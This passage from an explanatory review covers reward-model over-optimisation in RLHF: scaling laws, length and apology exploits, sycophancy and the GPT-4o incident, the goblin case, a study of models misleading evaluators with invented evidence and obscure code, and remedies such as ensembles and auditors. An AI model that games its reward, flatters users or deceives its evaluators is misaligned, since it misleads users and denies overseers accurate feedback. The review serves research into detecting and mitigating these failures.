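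### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model built on Llama 3.3 and proxies built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 answers to each. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

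They then fitted several curves to the peaks of ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters. The last column below is a new calculation from the same formulas. It gives the extra gain each curve predicts when comparisons increase from 300,000 to 3 million, as a share of the whole rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² of the fit | Predicted extra gain from ten times more data |
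|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 30% |
| log M | 0.990 | 37% |
| √M | 0.803 | 226% |
| M | 0.571 | 902% |

The experiment clearly rules out √M and M, but it doesn't establish √(log M), because log M fits almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies log M by only 2.0 and √(log M) by 1.4. If the two curves are matched at both ends of this range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxies slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The larger proxies favour √(log M), and with clean labels the difference is statistically significant.

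The choice between them hardly matters to a developer, because either way, ten times more comparisons would add about a third of what the first 300,000 added.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used gold reward to find each peak, so a developer who has to guess when to stop would do worse. If a proxy's peak lay beyond n = 8,192, its measured gain would be too low.

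The law also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their proxy reward (R² of 0.991). It held even though real gold rewards were not normally distributed. On four prompts they examined, every distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, but name both as next steps.

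Their smooth fit starts at 600 comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000. The threshold is probably specific to the older set-up. Gao and colleagues suspected it was an artefact, because larger reward models did not pass it with many fewer comparisons than small ones, contrary to other results inside OpenAI.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

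Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it over-optimises all the same. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three work on a margin, which is how much more the policy has raised the probability of the winning answer than that of the losing one:

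margin = τ × [log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))]

Here π is the policy, π₀ the starting policy and τ the weight of the implicit KL penalty. DPO applies the usual logistic loss to the margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. SLiC does not reward increasing the margin beyond 1. IPO uses the squared distance from 1, so it also penalises margins above 1.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of τ for each method. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to one from the dataset. As KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

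In the runs with weak penalties, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Memorisation through repetition can't explain this early peak, because the policy had not yet seen any comparison twice.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The study therefore confirms the rise and fall in quality and the usefulness of d, but it doesn't show which formula is right.

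In standard RLHF, quality falls because the policy writes unfamiliar answers and the reward model misjudges them. The direct methods don't sample from the policy during training. Their quality falls because the loss depends only on margins between compared answers. If training makes both answers in a pair a hundred times less likely, the margin and the loss stay the same. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on which. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. Splitting the probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does giving all of it to C, which appears in neither comparison.

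They confirmed this with a small network trained on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. Under all three methods, the network came to give substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. In the summarisation runs, too, the preferred summaries became less likely during training. As their likelihood dropped, win rates first rose and then fell. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes over-optimisation as recurring across RLHF, direct methods and selection among finished answers.

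### Does accuracy predict robustness?

Measuring a whole curve takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model. Developers would much rather use a benchmark score, usually accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly.

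If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy alone would determine what share of the proxy's gain is real. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for this share and solves them numerically, but they have an exact solution, cos²(π × accuracy). About a fifth of the gain is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine tenths at 90%.

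Their experiment shows how far actual reward models depart from this. They trained ten versions of one reward model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped, and used each version in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They then compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the achievable gold reward a policy gained by optimising that proxy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to give better results, but proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different ones. Optimisation caused almost no decline when one version was gold, but when another was, gold reward fell under nearly every proxy, which independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused.

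Other evidence suggests that accuracy separates bad reward models from good ones much better than it ranks good ones. Gao and colleagues found weak signs that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. Their models ranged from near chance to fairly good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared reward models that all had 44 million parameters and differed only slightly in loss. The one with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while some with lower losses did. In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, benchmark scores also gave a rough signal only among weak reward models.

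*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On each of three benchmarks, their scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was then trained against each model. Proxy reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

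They attribute the difference to judges making correct choices for bad reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap between the two models was about the same or larger on the other two benchmarks.

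The two reward models differ in many ways besides their reasoning, so comparing them can't establish that bad reasoning caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence by also training reward models to match the reference reasoning. Compared with training on the choices alone, this reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's mismatches on the same benchmark from 47% to 29%, while accuracy hardly changed. Policies trained with the resulting reward models did better in science, coding and following instructions. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the measure partly reflects how similar a model's reasoning is to Gemini's.

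### What a better benchmark would contain

How well a benchmark predicts over-optimisation depends partly on which solutions it compares. Kim and colleagues measured over-optimisation for 14 open reward models on mathematics problems and tested how well 16 benchmark designs predicted it. They measured it as the area between the proxy and gold curves up to n = 1,024, divided by the area under the gold curve. A design in the style of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, explained between 1% and 3% of the variation. It pairs a human solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF. The best design explained up to 94%. It used three correct and three incorrect solutions from assorted models, and a reward model passed only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one.

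The likely reason is that human solutions are shorter, averaging 219 tokens against 407 for machine-written ones. A reward model can distinguish the human solution in a pair from the machine-written one by style, without checking any mathematics. That shortcut doesn't work during optimisation, because all the candidates come from the same policy.

The 94% is somewhat optimistic, as it is the best result from 16 designs tested on only 14 reward models. But other designs that compared several solutions from different models also did well, mostly scoring above 80% with the same policy. Kim and colleagues also warn that the designs that best predicted over-optimisation under best-of-n were not the best at predicting results after PPO. One design had a correlation (r²) near 0.9 for best-of-n but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Their measure also counts any gap between the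 curves, so a proxy that exaggerates improvement scores badly even if gold reward never falls.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that a reward model's accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's answers don't come from the current policy. Yet when Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from the policy they went on to optimise, accuracy did not consistently become a better predictor of the optimised policy's performance. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for PPO were a top-ranked answer and a middling one, while for best-of-n they were a middling answer and a poor one. This is presumably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to be accurate on better answers.

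An accurate judge can also provide a poor training signal for reasons unrelated to over-optimisation. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave almost the same score to all four answers in each group the researchers examined. The training algorithm learns from score differences within a group, so it had little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters kept the scores further apart and produced the best policy in the comparison.

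A benchmark is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models. A short optimisation run with an independent check on the results is a more reliable way to choose among the rest than a difference of a point or two in benchmark accuracy.

### When the gold reward is also a model

In nearly all these experiments, the gold reward came from another model, which also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a remark about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a description of potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

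Errors that the proxy and gold models share are harder to notice, because a policy that exploits them raises both scores. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer, and their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. People are also less consistent than a fixed network, so they are harder for a proxy to imitate. Both considerations suggest that quality as judged by people would peak earlier and lower than these curves show.

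In mathematics, a program can check directly whether the final answer is correct. Kim and colleagues measured over-optimisation twice, once with a strong "gold" reward model standing in for true quality and once with correct answers. Nearly every benchmark design predicted the two measures about equally well, so a good gold model seems an adequate substitute for checking answers in mathematics. This result gives little assurance about tasks such as giving advice, where no program can check the answer.

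For those tasks, people have to be the final judges of quality. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment in which nine reward models chose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each model's choices to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from visitors to Chatbot Arena. That is about 1,350 votes per reward model for a single level of optimisation. Tracing a full curve would take a similar number at every point.

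## What language models exploit in training, and what limits it

A reward model learns whatever helps it distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones in its training comparisons, which can include features nobody meant to reward. Reinforcement learning then makes those features more common in the language model's responses, and the best-documented example is length.

### Length

When longer answers win most comparisons, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) estimates how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. It sorts answers into bins by length and compares scores before and after training within each bin. Better answers of the same length raise the scores within bins, while padding only moves answers from low-scoring bins to high-scoring ones. On WebGPT's comparisons, improvement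 within bins made up only 2% of the reward gain, and PPO with a reward for length alone did about as well as PPO with the reward model. Improvement within bins mattered more on Stack Exchange questions, probably because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

The 2% is a share of proxy reward. The other 98% may include some real improvement in quality, since some of the extra words may have been useful. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models against a frozen reward model and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports win rates both raw and adjusted for length. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers became 43% longer, and its win rate rose by 10.2 percentage points raw but only 6.4 adjusted. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers became 15% longer, and its win rate rose by 7.6 points raw and 5.5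 adjusted. Length therefore accounts for roughly a third of the apparent improvement in these runs.

### Apologies

Huang and colleagues also describe a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy therefore came to apologise persistently, until reinforcement learning broke down. This is a single case study, so it provides little evidence of how common such failures are.

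The apologetic replies may well have been preferred for good reasons. When a user points out a mistake or asks for something dangerous, the better reply often begins with an apology. A reward model that gives a higher score to any reply with an apology, whether or not it suits the situation, would still rank most of those pairs correctly. But a policy can add an apology to any answer. An apology takes only a few words, while padding takes several paragraphs, so reinforcement learning should find it quickly.

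### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this behaviour from the labels to the trained policy.

A reward model can learn to prefer agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Suppose that labellers choose the agreeing answer in 60% of these pairs and that the answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Optimisation with a KL penalty of weight τ then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/τ). If the starting policy agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, the optimal policy does so 27% of the time at τ = 1 and 94% at τ = 0.1, so a weak penalty can turn a mild labelling bias into nearly uniform agreement.

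Shapira and colleagues prove a general version:

change in rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) limits the increase for a policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs at the start. With the same labels and τ = 0.1, a policy that starts by agreeing once in 1,000 answers ends up doing so only about 5% of the time.

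Because m₁ is an average of exponentials, a few high scores can outweigh many low ones. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction in 60% of comparisons and the other 10% win only 1%, the average score of agreeing answers is slightly lower than that of corrections (by 0.09). Optimisation at τ = 1 still increases agreement from 20% to 25%, because the policy can drop the worst agreeing answers and keep the rest. Checking that a reward model scores corrections higher on average is therefore not enough to rule out an increase in agreement.

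To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the error is frequent, but the reward models do not reward agreement in general. The researchers then applied best-of-n to answers from an ordinary policy. As the theory predicts, increasing n made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

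The best-known case in a product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores a sycophantic answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the ratings score it 0.5 above. In a weighted average of the two, training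 favours the sycophantic answer once the ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight.

These ratings came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings lead to more sycophantic rewards than independent labels do, because a person with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. OpenAI's account can't confirm or refute this, because the company calls its assessment early and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data.

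OpenAI released the new model after its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback instead.

### Answers that persuade without being right

User approval is a poor check on a policy that has learned to please users, and it may be just as poor a check on one that has learned to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this second problem with human evaluators. (They are a different team from Wen, Lou and colleagues, who studied reward-model accuracy.)

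In the first task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on careful human judgements of similar answers and arguments. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

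| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a change of −1.8 points for the first result, which it reanalyses as an example of a sudden jump between styles of behaviour. Even before training, the reading model invented evidence, but this was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and quoted made-up statistics that evaluators found authoritative. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer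 helper functions. Evaluators could not easily read them and relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people much less often, which points to the flawed rewards as the cause.

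However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs in the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that these bugs made the set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for a significant part of the results. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures may accurately describe how people judged those policies, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. *The Policy Cliff* relies on the same figures and so adds no independent support.

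### Goblins in ChatGPT

A less serious but much better documented case comes from production models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators later found that "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

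OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language. An audit compared answers that used the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, answers containing either word tended to earn a higher reward. OpenAI does not explain how it built this reward, so it may not have been a model trained on preferences, but as with length and apologies, a superficial feature earned a higher score and training made it more common.

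The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but creature words also became more frequent when it was off, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI had also reused some of the policy's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which gave the habit a second way to spread. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. Removing a faulty reward evidently doesn't remove what the policy learned from it, or the data that the policy has already written.

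### Holding the policy back

Remedies can restrict the policy, improve the reward model or change the comparisons. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested several of them on the same tasks. For sycophancy, they trained a reward model on Anthropic's public preference data and measured how well the resulting policies stuck to correct answers when a user disagreed. Separate runs measured the length of answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

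| Method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| PPO, no remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 |
| Two-headed reward model (ODIN) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 |
| Retraining on answers where an ensemble disagrees | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 |
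| Retraining on deliberately sought exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

Beigi and colleagues developed the auditor themselves, so its lead over the others needs independent confirmation. This is less of a concern for the comparison among the older remedies.

The KL penalty undid about 41% of the increase in sycophancy, but also about 26% of the gain in helpfulness. It doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it penalises both. In the example where 60% of labels favour agreement, sycophancy rises at every value of τ, though a larger τ makes the rise smaller.

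Early stopping, which ends a run before the policy has drifted too far, worked as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Beigi and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include it. Stopping at the right time requires a measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. A developer who relied on user approval would have had no reason to stop training the sycophantic GPT-4o. A particular fault may also grow from the start of training. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, agreement changes by approximately the covariance between agreement and reward, divided by τ. If this covariance is positive, sycophancy increases from the first steps. Average quality can still rise because other improvements outweigh the harm, so stopping at its peak keeps whatever sycophancy the policy has acquired by then.

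### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points, whose scores developers combine. If one model happens to overrate a strange answer, the others may not. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The average of n models then has an error variance of

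s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to three fifths if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce the variance below half. A cautious version of this method also lowers the score of any answer on which the models disagree, since disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike their training data.

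In Beigi and colleagues' test, averaging reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8%, slightly better than the KL penalty, but the ensemble's policy was less helpful (66.9 against 70.1). The ensemble did clearly better than the penalty on length, at 219 tokens against 261.

Ensembles don't remove errors that all their models share. If labellers favour the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs, every model trained on those labels will learn a reward gap of about 0.41, and so will their average. Because the models agree on this gap, a penalty for disagreement won't reduce it. Beigi and colleagues use this to explain why a method that finds answers on which an ensemble disagrees, then retrains the reward model on them, had limited success, ending 11.2 points above the auditor on sycophancy. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable defence against chance errors in training, such as high scores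 for rare tokens, but a poor one against biases in the labels.

Ensembles are also expensive, since developers have to train several large models and run all of them on every answer.

### Removing the wrong features from the score

If developers know what a policy exploits, they can try to remove it from the reward. ODIN gives the reward model two output heads trained to carry separate information, so that one can capture the effect of length while the other scores content. Compared with plain PPO, this shortened answers from 341 tokens to 192. Their overlap with reference summaries hardly changed (24.3 against 24.1), and GPT-4o preferred them to the starting policy's answers 62.4% of the time, up from 56.2%. But developers have to identify a feature before they can remove it this way, and they would not have anticipated one such as goblins.

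Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would keep sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = τ × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the 60% example the penalty is 0.41 for any τ, exactly the gap that the biased labels created. The correction leaves all other preferences intact, but the policy remains as sycophantic as it was at the start. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and can tell that the belief is false. The policy may learn to exploit the detector in turn. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

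Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to reduce over-optimisation without having to name the bad features. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors, most of them zero, and multiplies each factor by a weight shared across all answers. Training pushes these weights towards zero unless they help to explain the labels. The model also treats both factors and weights as uncertain, so its output can reflect uncertainty instead of being one confident score. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with strong baselines. A preference for few factors should remove features that explain little, but length often explains a great deal. Sparsity alone can't separate a useful factor from a spurious one that predicts the labels equally well.

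Another approach is to infer from the trained policy what reward it learned to pursue. In *IR³*, a separate paper from their work on auditing, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this by using the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem in reverse. The log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy gives the answer's reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. In practice, they mix one answer from the trained policy with several from the starting policy and train a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network's scores serve as the estimate of the reward.

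The method then breaks this reward down into a sum of simpler features and flags any feature whose contribution on known examples of hacking is at least two standard deviations above normal. Further training can drop the flagged features from the reward or penalise them. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones, and the flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision. Hacking fell, while other abilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. The main limitation is that the set of known examples cannot include persuasive errors that nobody has recognised.

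### Looking for exploits before the policy does

The auditor method generates its own examples. In the first stage, a policy called the hacker learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model. At the same time, a small classifier called the auditor learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good answers. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, because an excellent answer and an overrated one can get the same score. The hacker loses reward when the auditor detects an exploit, so it has to keep finding new ones.

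Only some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are exploits, so Beigi and colleagues use a rule to choose the bad examples. For each prompt, they take the direction in activation space from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The hacker's answer counts as an exploit if it scores above the preferred answer but lies in a different direction.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward multiplied by the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. An answer with a score of 5 and a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.5. The resulting policy was almost as helpful as one trained with plain PPO, and its sycophancy rate rose by only 2.3 points.

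Multiplying a negative score by a small probability raises it, so under this formula an answer with a score of −2 would rise to −0.2 if the auditor was 90% sure that it was an exploit. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so developers would have to shift them above zero before using the formula.

The auditor also stays fixed during the second stage. Beigi and colleagues argue that it should still work, because its training opponent was under more pressure to evade it than an ordinary policy would be. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others, which is some evidence that it generalises. But exploits generalise too. A hacker trained only to cheat on coding tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic, even though sycophancy was not rewarded. It is still unknown how well the auditor would handle a kind of exploit that no hacker had found.

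### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

If a reward model has not been trained on the policy's new answers, the most direct remedy is to add them to its training data. In iterated training, developers optimise the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its latest answers, update the reward model and repeat.

The three-answer example from Gans shows why this should help and how it could fail. Answer C, the overrated one, has a probability of 2% under the starting policy, so only about 4% of random pairs compare C with something better. If optimisation raises C's probability to 87%, as best-of-100 does, about 23% of pairs from the new policy contain exactly one C, and labellers would soon correct its score. But if optimisation continues until the policy always returns C, every pair compares C with itself and the labels give no information about its score. Comparing the new policy's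 answers with the starting policy's avoids this problem. About 85% of such pairs contain exactly one C when its probability under the new policy is 87%, and 98% do once the new policy always returns it.

Beigi and colleagues tested a variant of this remedy. They retrained the reward model in the usual way on the hacker's answers, then ran PPO against the new version. Sycophancy was 43.1%, compared with 67.6% under the original reward model, and answers were 184 tokens long instead of 341. Only the auditor's results were better on these measures. But about a quarter of the increase in sycophancy remained, and helpfulness was 70.4 instead of 79.2.

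Collecting human labels for every round would be slow and expensive, so Huang and colleagues update the reward model without them at every training step. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with the text of the answer, so its input changes as the policy changes. After each policy update, they train the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. To save computation, they update only the output layer and a small module that reads the activations. An additional loss term spreads out the scores within each group of answers, because the scores tend to bunch together late in training.

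With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the length-adjusted win rate was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% when the reward model stayed frozen and 22.9% before reinforcement learning. Updating only the output layer, without the policy's activations, gave 31.0%. Replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%, worse than keeping the reward model frozen, so the activations seem to contain useful information.

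Because the reward model labels its own training pairs, training can reinforce its mistakes. If it overrates apologies, the answer with the most apologies will often win, and the update will strengthen that preference. Such errors did not outweigh the gains in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on separate, independently labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. However, their prompts came from the same dataset as those comparisons, and a reward model with a worse initial flaw might do less well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

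### Repairing a reward with a few preferences

A reward may be mostly right and badly wrong about a few things. In that case, it should take fewer labels to correct it than to learn a new one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and add a learned correction:

new reward = proxy reward + correction

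One method optimises a policy for the current reward, then collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a trusted reference policy's. It fits a reward correction to those preferences and repeats the process.

The loss for the correction has three parts. The first is the usual loss on preferences. The second keeps the correction near zero on pairs the original proxy ranks correctly. The third keeps it near zero on the preferred behaviour in pairs the proxy ranks wrongly, which makes it easier to fix the ranking by lowering the rejected behaviour's score than by raising the preferred one's. The design assumes that most harmful errors are overestimates, which fits the exploits described here. In Gans's example, answer C has a proxy reward of 0.64, just above A's 0.62. Lowering C by 0.2 puts all three answers in their true order without changing the scores of A and B. The second and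 third parts fade over successive rounds, so the correction can eventually fit the preferences even if the assumption is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated control problems known for reward hacking. It consistently matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch or modified the proxy in other ways, and it needed substantially fewer preferences to learn good policies. The proxies were hand-written rewards for sequences of actions, so the results may not apply to a language model's reward, where an overrated feature such as a confident tone can appear in almost any answer.

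The preferences were also simulated, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They contained random mistakes but no systematic bias, so more labels always brought the correction closer to the truth. If labellers chose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs, the repaired reward would be as biased towards agreement as an ordinary reward model trained on their labels.

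## Searching among answers with a reward model

A policy trained against a flawed reward keeps the habits it learns, as in OpenAI's goblin case. Search avoids this because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes several candidate answers, a reward model scores them, and the scores determine which ones to return or develop further. A developer can also use more search on some questions than on others. But search still favours answers that the reward model overrates, and some methods apply far more optimisation pressure than best-of-n.

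### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n samples, so it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Soft best-of-n also draws and scores n answers, but it then chooses among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of choosing answer i is

exp(rᵢ/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₙ/τ)]

where r is the proxy reward and τ, the temperature, sets how much the scores matter. With τ close to zero this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large τ it is a random pick. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the result approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised training problem with the same τ. A developer can therefore approximate the policy that RLHF aims for without any training. Stronger selection needs more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound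 puts soft best-of-100 within 0.014 nats of the exact solution at τ = 0.5, but the same guarantee at τ = 0.1 takes about 400,000 samples.

In Gans's three-answer example, soft best-of-100 with τ = 0.03 returns the overrated answer C about 7% of the time, compared with 87% for ordinary best-of-100. The average true value is 0.86 with soft best-of-100 and 0.47 with the ordinary version. Drawing more samples does almost no further harm, because the distribution converges to the exact solution instead of moving towards C.

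### Beam search

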